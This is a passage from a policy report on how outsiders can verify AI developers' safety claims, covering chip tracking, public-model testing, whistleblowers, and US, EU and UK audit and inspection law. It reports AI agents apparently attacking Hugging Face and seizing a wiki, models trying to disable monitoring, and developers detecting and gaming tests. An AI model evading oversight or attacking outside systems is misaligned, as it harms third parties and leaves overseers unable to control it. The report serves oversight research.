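Satellites could help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations but would be nearly useless for a limit of 10²⁴, the level above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. On the same assumptions as before, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to pass 10²⁶ operations, while 100 chips in a single container would pass 10²⁴ in the same time.

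Electricity records could reveal some smaller sites, but the utility has to hand them over, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip cluster. A state has more ways to hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

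### Sales and customs records

Chip makers' accounts show roughly how many AI chips they have sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from Nvidia's revenue, about half of which comes from a handful of cloud companies. Epoch divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. For example, it attributes about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 to Microsoft.

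Small mistakes in such figures can involve many chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that staff had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the category "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. That is as much computing as a dozen sites the size of Horinger. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company. Many of the rest belong to Chinese owners or smaller firms, but Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million may have no known owner.

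Import records allow a more specific test. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its data centres. The difference of about 50,000 needs an explanation, but it does not show where the chips went, and Megaspeed denies sending any to China. Nvidia presumably needed Megaspeed's cooperation to count the 86,000.

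Customs records don't reliably capture smuggled chips, so analysts have to estimate how many there are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two estimates. The first started with indictments and press reports, which alleged the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. Together they gave a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This evidence is enough to show that smuggling is a serious problem, but it is too rough to rule out undeclared chips at a particular developer.

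### Testing the public product

Anyone with an account can question a public AI model, and skilled researchers have learned more this way than developers intended. At an October 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology-policy blog, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discussed attacks that extracted personal information from a model's training data or copied part of a commercial model. In one attack, he and his colleagues recovered a complete layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

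Developers can still withdraw an ordinary customer's access. Their terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering a model, and a tester may have to do both. The image-generator company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its product would produce near-copies of film stills. In 2024 OpenAI sent warnings to users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. These terms have legitimate uses, because criminals trying to bypass safeguards send much the same requests as researchers.

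The law restricts testers less than the terms of service do, but it is still uncertain. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people do not commit computer fraud merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. A tester with a valid account is therefore probably safe from prosecution under that law, but one who returns under a false name after a ban takes a greater risk. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it may not cover other research, such as studies of racial bias. The UK's Computer Misuse Act had no defence for good-faith research when Parliament passed it in 1990.

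In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues called for a "safe harbour" in which developers would promise not to sue researchers who tested in good faith and reported flaws responsibly, and would not suspend their accounts. The legal promise alone would achieve little, since developers could still stop the testing by suspending accounts. Hundreds of people signed a letter in support, and many speakers at the October workshop agreed that testers needed more protection.

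OpenAI extended an existing promise to security researchers to cover some research on model safety. Developers also pay for reports of certain flaws, but often under conditions that independent testing was supposed to avoid. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a general way around the biology safeguards of its ChatGPT agent, testers had to apply for a place and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

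Models with published weights are much easier to test. A researcher can download the weights and run the model privately, so the developer cannot close the researcher's account or see the questions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. Developers can avoid this kind of scrutiny by not publishing their weights.

### When the company recognises the test

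A company that knows who is testing its product can send that person safer answers. It might recognise a tester from payment details, network addresses or a known set of questions. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving the cars on ordinary roads, and they didn't need Volkswagen's permission to do this.

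If a model gives a dangerous answer to 4 per cent of a certain kind of request, a tester who sends 74 such requests at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If the developer recognises nine in ten of the requests as tests and answers those safely, the tester sees a rate of 0.4 per cent and needs about 750 requests for the same chance. If the developer recognises and safely answers every test, the tester will see no dangerous answers, however many requests they send. Testers can make recognition harder by using ordinary accounts and new questions, but a developer can make it easier by requiring customers to prove their identity.

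Choosing the questions carefully doesn't solve the problem either. Godinot and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied a company that may change its model after an audit as long as the new version gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions can beat random sampling at estimating properties such as whether the model treats two groups of people equally, because its answers to the auditor don't constrain its answers to other questions. Large language models can memorise a great deal, so auditors should expect to be close to this worst case.

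Companies can also submit a different model for testing from the one they release, and disclose this fully or only in part. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in a public ranking, and it differed from the version Meta released. Outsiders could discover this by comparing it with the released version. They can't do the same for a model that a developer uses only internally, because they can't send it requests.

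### Whistleblowers

Employees can report on the internal models, training runs and decisions that outsiders cannot see. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims, including how developers build models and how manufacturers produce chips. Such programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

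If 200 people know a secret and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that it comes out is 87 per cent. With 20 people, the chance is 18 per cent. But colleagues influence one another, and a public dismissal can discourage all of them at once. This is one reason OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers matters beyond their own cases.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees. Developers may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other staff must rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking but not of dangerous conduct that is legal. The AI law protects reports to the state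 attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not mention journalists or outside assessors, so an engineer who took a concern directly to METR might have no protection under it.

The EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. It also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

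Contracts can discourage former employees from speaking out even where the law protects them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

A whistleblower's account also needs corroboration. One engineer may have seen only part of a project or misunderstood it, and the company usually holds the documents that would confirm or refute the account. Outsiders can check a report of a secret data centre by looking at the building, but to check a report that managers ignored a warning, they need someone to produce the warning or a court to order its release.

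### Disclosure by victims

When a developer's AI causes harm outside the company, people who don't work for the developer can see the harm and report it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026. According to OpenAI's later account, it found four days after the disclosure that its agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI therefore could not decide whether the public would hear of the incident.

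A victim can describe the damage much better than its cause. When OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki, only someone with OpenAI's transcripts could explain the cause. Victims have to notice the harm, and the volunteers who run a small website like that wiki may have no security staff. Victims must also be willing to publicise the harm, which may be awkward for a business that depends on the developer.

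Many serious failures have no victim. If a model tries to disable its monitoring and a safeguard stops it, nobody outside the company has anything to report. Victims' disclosures therefore probably give a distorted picture of how often models misbehave, because they include only the attempts that reached someone outside the company.

### Which claims outsiders can test

The table matches the sources described above to claims that a developer might make. "None" means no outside source can test the claim, although an employee could still report doubts about it.

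| Claim | Sources that can test it | How far the test goes |
|---|---|---|
| "Our new data centre is finished" | Satellite and thermal images | Usually settles it for a large site |
| "This site has at most 50,000 chips" | Cooling equipment, permits, power supply | Power usually within a factor of 1.4; the chip count is less certain if the model is unknown |
| "We have declared all our chips" | Sales and customs records, whistleblowers | Can expose a large gap; cannot rule out smuggled or rented chips |
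| "No training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations" | Estimates of total capacity, whistleblowers | Can confirm it only if the developer has too few chips for such a run |
| "Our public model refuses to help build weapons" | Tests through ordinary accounts | Can disprove it; a clean result means little if the company recognises the tests |
| "We have disclosed every serious incident" | Victims, whistleblowers | One undisclosed incident disproves it; nothing can confirm it |
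| "Our internal models are as safe as those we sell" | Whistleblowers, victims | May disprove it; cannot confirm it |
| "Our training did not reward models for evading oversight" | None | Requires training records and intermediate copies of the model |
| "Our monitoring would catch an agent that tried to evade it" | None | Requires access to the monitoring system |

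## Laws that give access without the developer's agreement

A law can require a developer to open training records and monitoring systems that outsiders could not otherwise reach. It can let officials enter a building, require the company to hire an auditor, or let an agency demand documents and go to court if the company doesn't provide them. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits, and the European Commission can demand documents and access to a model. In the United States, the Constitution limits officials' power to enter a data centre.

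### When American officials can enter a business

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It limits what Congress or a state can let an official do when a developer refuses access, but it does not apply to an assessor whom the developer invited.

The Supreme Court set the basic rule for inspections in two 1967 cases. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, San Francisco had prosecuted a tenant for refusing to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The Court held that he was entitled to refuse, but that inspectors could get a warrant without evidence of a violation at his address. They only needed reasonable standards for choosing buildings, such as a building's age or the time since its last inspection.

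*See v. City of Seattle* extended the warrant requirement to a locked warehouse whose owner had turned away a fire inspector. The Court also said an agency could subpoena a company's documents if the demand was limited, relevant and specific. The company could ask a court to review the demand before facing any penalty for refusing.

Congress passed a workplace safety law that let federal inspectors enter businesses without a warrant. In 1975 the owner of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho refused to let an inspector into the firm's working areas after learning that nobody had complained about him. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). The government had argued that employers would hide hazards while inspectors went to a judge. The Court replied that inspectors could get a warrant without telling the employer, and that a general plan for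 choosing workplaces by neutral criteria would be enough to justify the warrant.

The Court has made an exception for a few closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld an inspection in which police officers, acting under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, entered a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Court set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without warrants must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the statute must limit the time, place and scope of inspections tightly enough to replace a warrant.

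In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. A city law required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck the law down by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. It said it had only ever treated four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, even though cities had long licensed and inspected them.

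### A data centre and a model's records

Congress has not created an inspection programme for AI training. The nearest thing to one was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs and their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

If Congress created a programme, the Fourth Amendment would do little to stop inspectors from counting chips. They could show a judge that they had picked sites at random from a registry of data centres, and get a warrant for those sites without warning the operators. An operator who then refused them entry would be defying a court order. Shavit recommended random sampling for statistical reasons, but it also fits the Supreme Court's requirement that inspectors choose sites by neutral criteria.

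An agency usually has to ask a developer for its records, and under *Patel* the developer must have a chance to object that the request is too broad before it faces a penalty. It cannot object that the records would incriminate it, because the Court has held for more than a century that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The delay matters more for AI than for hotels because a digital log is far easier to alter than a paper register. In *Patel* the Court allowed officers who reasonably suspected tampering to guard the records until the hearing. For digital logs, a judge could order the developer to hand over a hash of them on the day of the demand, which would expose later changes.

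An operator's consent may not be enough when the developer rents the space. In 1964 the US Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not let the police into a guest's room, and courts have treated landlords similarly. An operator that rents out a locked section of its building probably can't consent to an inspection of that section on the tenant's behalf, although it can show inspectors its own electricity meters.

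### What American courts have not settled

No court has decided whether advanced AI is a closely regulated industry. The government could point to the danger to the public, which the Court stressed in *Patel* when it distinguished hotels from the four industries it had recognized as closely regulated. A developer would answer that the first state laws on the subject are barely a year old and that most of them only require companies to publish documents. Under *Burger*'s second condition, the case for entering without a warrant would probably be stronger for inspecting model checkpoints than for counting chips. Someone can delete a checkpoint in seconds, but nobody can move 50,000 chips before an inspector gets a warrant.

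It is harder to apply the older cases to permanent monitoring, such as cameras, network taps and location checks, because those cases concern temporary visits. In 2023 a federal appeals court threw out a rule that required charter fishing boats to carry satellite trackers, and wrote that the government had "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment". The ruling binds courts in only three states, but an operator who objected to trackers on its chips would cite it.

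Courts might also reject a law that requires cloud companies to report on their customers in bulk. The government can often get a customer's records from a business without the customer's consent, but the business can object on its own behalf. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over data on all their hosts every month, finding that it was probably an unreasonable search of the companies. A law that required cloud companies to report only large customers' computing would be narrower, so courts might accept it.

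Audits by private firms could also count as government searches. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as searches because federal rules encouraged the tests and in some cases required them. If a court took the same view of compulsory AI audits, developers would be entitled to a review before paying any penalty for refusing an audit.

Officials have more freedom to observe a site from outside. When Dow Chemical refused a second inspection of a plant in Michigan, the Environmental Protection Agency hired an aerial photographer, and in 1986 the Supreme Court held that taking the photographs was not a search. In 2001 it held that pointing a thermal camera at a home was a search. Whether the 2001 ruling applies to heat from a data centre is an open question, though a company has a much weaker claim to privacy in its cooling towers than a family has in its home.

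### What the states and Congress have written

American legislators have so far left inspections alone and concentrated on audits and disclosure. The table compares the laws and the main federal bill.

| Law or bill | Who picks the auditor | Access owed to the auditor | What the developer may withhold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Trade secrets and security details, from the public and the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
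| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | None | Everything | None for declining an audit |
| New York RAISE Act: from 2027 | No audit required | None | Trade secrets and security details, from published documents | $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the disclosure rules |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): yearly audit | The developer | Materials, records, staff and systems | Trade secrets and security details, from the public | $1 million per violation per day |
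| FRONTIER Act (bill): continuing assessment of the largest developers | The developer, among organisations with a federal licence | The same, unredacted and on request | Trade secrets, security details and personal data, from the public | $1 million per violation per day |

### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The House had passed it by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

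The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The developer can still choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and switch auditors the following year. Polluting plants in Gujarat had much the same freedom under the audit system that produced so many false readings.

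The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's own plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so a less demanding plan makes the audit easier to pass. But the same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check this properly, an auditor has to compare the developer's public statements with its records, and so has a good argument for seeing the records.

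The Act entitles the auditor to materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but it does not mention interviews. Brundage and colleagues include access to key staff even at their lowest level of assurance. An auditor could argue that interviews are unavoidable because the report must assess whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out the plan. A developer could reply that the legislature meant documents when it wrote "materials".

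The developer can require the auditor to do all its reading on the developer's premises, without taking notes or copies. These rules protect secrets much as OpenAI's did in its pilot with METR and Redwood, but banning notes makes it hard to compare hundreds of documents. The Act also provides no way to settle a dispute about what is "reasonably necessary". Its audit provisions do not authorise the auditor to report a refusal to the attorney general, and doing so would mean reporting its own client.

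The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, and officials who ask for the report are entitled only to that version. The developer must explain what kind of information it removed and why, unless the explanation would reveal the secret information. The Act also exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps by subpoena.

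Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could therefore withhold a document from its auditor until the attorney general learned of the refusal, sued and proved that the document was necessary.

Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and, as far as is known, did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether they had.

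### California and New York

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a California agency to set criteria for AI auditors, or "independent verification organisations", by January 2028. The agency will consider an applicant's expertise, finances and independence from the companies it assesses, and can suspend or remove organisations that mislead. But the law does not require any developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

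The law may still put some pressure on developers to arrange audits. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but does not decide the case. A developer that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to arrange an audit, though it would prefer one that it can show to a jury. AB 1405, which Newsom signed at the same time, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. The registry can help customers avoid a bad auditor, but it doesn't give auditors access to a developer's files.

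New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier law on frontier AI, SB 53, rely on the developer's own account. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), such laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They also have to disclose how far they used outside assessors, but they don't have to use any. New York's legislators dropped a compulsory yearly audit that was in an early version of their bill.

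The three states' laws otherwise follow a common template with shared definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports the template as the basis for a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". A common template saves developers from following three sets of rules and gives each state a reason not to add an audit that the others lack.

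### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The bill would give auditors much more access than Illinois law does.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to hire an auditor every year. The terms largely copy the Illinois law, but the auditor could also demand access to staff and systems. The Commerce Department would get an unredacted copy of whatever the developer published with redactions. (Another clause gives officials only a redacted audit report on request, so the drafters still have some tidying to do.)

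A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously, including its internal use of models. The verifier would report at least every six months, or more often if it decided that was necessary. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, whereas the yearly auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own plan.

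The bill changes several of the terms that weakened the voluntary assessments of 2026:

- The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it before officials read it.
- The report would have to describe any important limit on scope or access, and a senior member of the verifier's staff would have to certify that it left out nothing material.
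- Officials who thought a redaction too broad could have the department review it within 30 days, with the full text in front of them.
- The verifier could refer a refusal of access to the US attorney general, who could sue for up to $1 million a day and ask a court to order access.

The developer would still choose its verifier from the list of licence holders, and the bill does not stop it from switching to another. Licensing should limit the resulting pressure on verifiers to be lenient. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier that softened a report to keep a client would therefore risk losing its whole business. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This may lead more organisations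 to apply for licences, but victims would have little recourse against a careless verifier.

The government would get no power of its own to enter a developer's offices or a data centre. It could read the verifier's full report and supporting material, and order an extra assessment after an incident. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development or use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. The Secretary would largely depend on evidence from the verifier, the developer or a whistleblower.

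The daily penalties may also conflict with *Patel*. A developer that believed a request went too far could refuse and argue its case when the attorney general sued, but the possible penalty would grow by $1 million a day in the meantime. If it lost after 60 days, it could owe up to $60 million. Courts might require a faster way to contest a request, or stop the penalty from growing while a developer pursued a reasonable objection.

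The bill would stop states from imposing their own audits on AI developers. According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said the bill would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined bill could reach the House floor in December. If Congress passed it then, the first yearly federal audit could be due around the same time as the Illinois one. Verifiers would start work later, because developers would have up to a year after the department licensed the first available organisation.

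### Subpoenas, the FTC and California's lawsuit

General laws on business conduct already let officials demand a developer's documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can order a company to answer questions in a special report, even if it doesn't suspect the company of anything. It did this in January 2024 when it studied the investments that linked Anthropic and OpenAI to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the FTC is investigating a possible violation, it can also issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony. OpenAI received one in 2023.

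An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. A company that objects to a civil investigative demand can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal judge to order compliance, and the company risks contempt of court only if it disobeys that order. The judge normally considers only whether the agency has authority to investigate, the demand is reasonably clear, and the documents are relevant. A company can rarely withhold a document from the FTC because it contains trade secrets, which the agency must keep confidential. So officials may eventually read what METR could not publish, but the public will learn of it only if the FTC brings a case or writes a report.

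California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that it had been transparent about the incident. No court has ruled on the claims.

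The lawsuit's figure of 80 incidents comes from what OpenAI told Bonta's office. This gave the state a count that neither satellites nor victims could have supplied, but the state cannot yet tell whether it is complete, because OpenAI decided what to include. The complaint says the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

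The lawsuit lets the state seek evidence from OpenAI through discovery. California's discovery rules let a party demand documents, question witnesses under oath, and inspect or test the other side's property. Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawyers could request the internal messages that outside assessors never saw, and could question an engineer without OpenAI approving the choice. If OpenAI disobeyed a court order to produce evidence, the judge could fine it or treat a disputed fact as proven against it.

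Discovery has drawbacks as a safety check. It covers only what bears on the state's claims, takes months or years, and excludes confidential legal advice. OpenAI can ask the judge to keep sensitive evidence secret, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees any of it. The state can sue only when it has grounds to allege a violation, so it learns about failures only after they happen.

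The size of the penalties the state seeks depends on how the court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents would come to at most $200,000 if each counted once. The count can be much higher when a company misleads many people. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a court to order changes in its practices, which may matter more to the company.

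### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission direct authority over developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Commission normally starts by asking for documents. Under Article 91 it can require a developer to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, and any other information needed to judge whether the developer has complied. The AI Office, which does this work within the Commission, may talk to the developer before the Commission sends a formal request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission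 can ask it to send a request.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks on a European scale, especially after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this, so the developer does not choose its assessor. It can demand access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad enough to cover much deeper access than customers have, though a developer could dispute whether a particular request, such as one for the complete weights, was appropriate.

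Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first discuss remedies with the developer, and it can make the developer's promises legally binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses documents or access, or gives misleading information. The maximum is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

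These articles do not give the Commission the power to enter premises, which it has had in competition cases for decades. In those cases, its officials can arrive unannounced at a company suspected of price-fixing, search offices and computers, copy records, seal rooms and question staff on the spot. If the company resists, national police can help them get in. Refusing an inspection can cost a company 1 per cent of its turnover, plus up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day the refusal continues. The Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 because someone had broken a seal overnight. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million after an employee deleted messages during an inspection.

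The Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers large online platforms, gives the Commission similar rights of entry, so EU legislators probably left them out of the rules on AI models deliberately. An official with access only through documents and a programming interface depends on the developer to find the right records and connect the right model. A large fine for misleading answers discourages lying but doesn't help an official detect it. Rights of entry would still have helped less than they do in price-fixing cases, because most leading developers keep their staff and computers in the United States, where EU officials cannot carry out searches.

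The Commission's authority over models that never leave the company is also uncertain. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and its preamble largely excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not cover its most capable research model, though the Commission might answer that the model helped to build or test one that the developer sells in Europe. The fired OpenAI researchers' concerns and the Hugging Face attack both involved work inside the company, so this gap matters more than it probably seemed to when legislators negotiated the text.

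Outsiders may not know when the Commission uses these powers, because the Act does not require it to publish its requests. A fine was very unlikely in the first four months, because the Commission would first have had to send a request, wait for the deadline, issue its findings and hear the developer. The Commission had promised that, until August 2026, it would work with signatories of the Code of Practice on any early shortcomings. The possibility of a fine should now make the AI Office's informal questions harder to ignore.

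### Voluntary and compulsory checks in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than most regulators but no legal right to see a model. Developers give it access under agreements, often before release, but they can do so late. In August 2025 Time reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it to the public. The delay broke no British law, although Google had signed an international pledge on AI safety the year before.

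The institute's position has some advantages. It can test a model without having to decide whether the developer broke a rule, and it has published joint work with developers on weaknesses in their safeguards. But if a developer stopped cooperating, the institute could test only what any customer can buy.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has audited organisations both with and without their consent. If an organisation agrees to an audit, the two sides settle the scope together. If it won't agree, the ICO can serve an assessment notice under the Data Protection Act 2018. The notice can require the organisation to let officials in, show them documents and equipment, let them watch how it handles personal data, and make staff available for interview. It cannot require the organisation to disclose communications with lawyers about data-protection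 law. An organisation that ignores the notice risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO carried out consensual audits of developers and suppliers of AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools filtered candidates by protected characteristics or inferred their gender or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. After campaign groups complained about the national database of pupils, the ICO carried out a compulsory audit of the Department for Education in 2020. It made 139 recommendations, more than 60 per cent of them urgent or high priority.

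The two results cannot show which method reveals more, because the ICO chose the organisations for different reasons. But they suggest that consent works well for companies that want advice and have little to fear from an audit. The recruitment companies could also expect that the ICO might issue a notice if they refused, whereas a developer that turns down the AI Security Institute faces no such risk.

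Regulators with legal powers can still be slow to gain access. In March 2018 the ICO was investigating Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The ICO demanded access to the company's records on 7 March, got no satisfactory answer and announced that it would seek a warrant. On 19 March auditors hired by Facebook were already inside Cambridge Analytica's London office with the company's consent, and left only at the ICO's request. A judge granted the warrant on 23 March, and officers searched the office that night, more than two weeks after the company learned that the ICO wanted its records.

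The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lets the Information Commissioner's Office shorten the notice period when a case is urgent, and in some cases inspect without notice. In ordinary cases, an organisation can appeal to a tribunal and need not comply until the tribunal decides, which gives it much the same protection as American companies have under *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*.

In 2025, Parliament also gave the regulator the power to make an organisation commission and pay for an expert report on its handling of data. The organisation nominates the expert, but the regulator can reject the choice and appoint someone else.

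## How to write rules so that a refusal does not end the check

Even a developer with a legal duty to open its records can turn the inspector away and pay the fine, leaving the inspector knowing little more about the model than before. Rule writers therefore have to decide in advance what outsiders may conclude from a refusal, what consequences the developer will face, and how the check can continue without the withheld evidence.

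### What outsiders can infer from a refusal

Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why silence should count as bad news when sellers know how good their product is and can prove it at no cost.

Suppose product quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each equally likely. Buyers might at first assume that a silent seller has an average product, a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 then gain by proving it, so only sellers with 3 or less stay silent, and buyers lower their estimate for silent sellers to 2. Now sellers with a 3 gain by proving it too. The estimate falls to 1.5, sellers with a 2 prove their quality, and only sellers with a 1 stay silent. By this reasoning, developers with good safety practices would open their records without being forced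 to, and outsiders could assume the worst about the rest.

The argument depends on firms being able to offer proof without harming themselves. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that if disclosure helps competitors, firms with fairly good news may also withhold it. An AI developer with a valuable training method is in that position.

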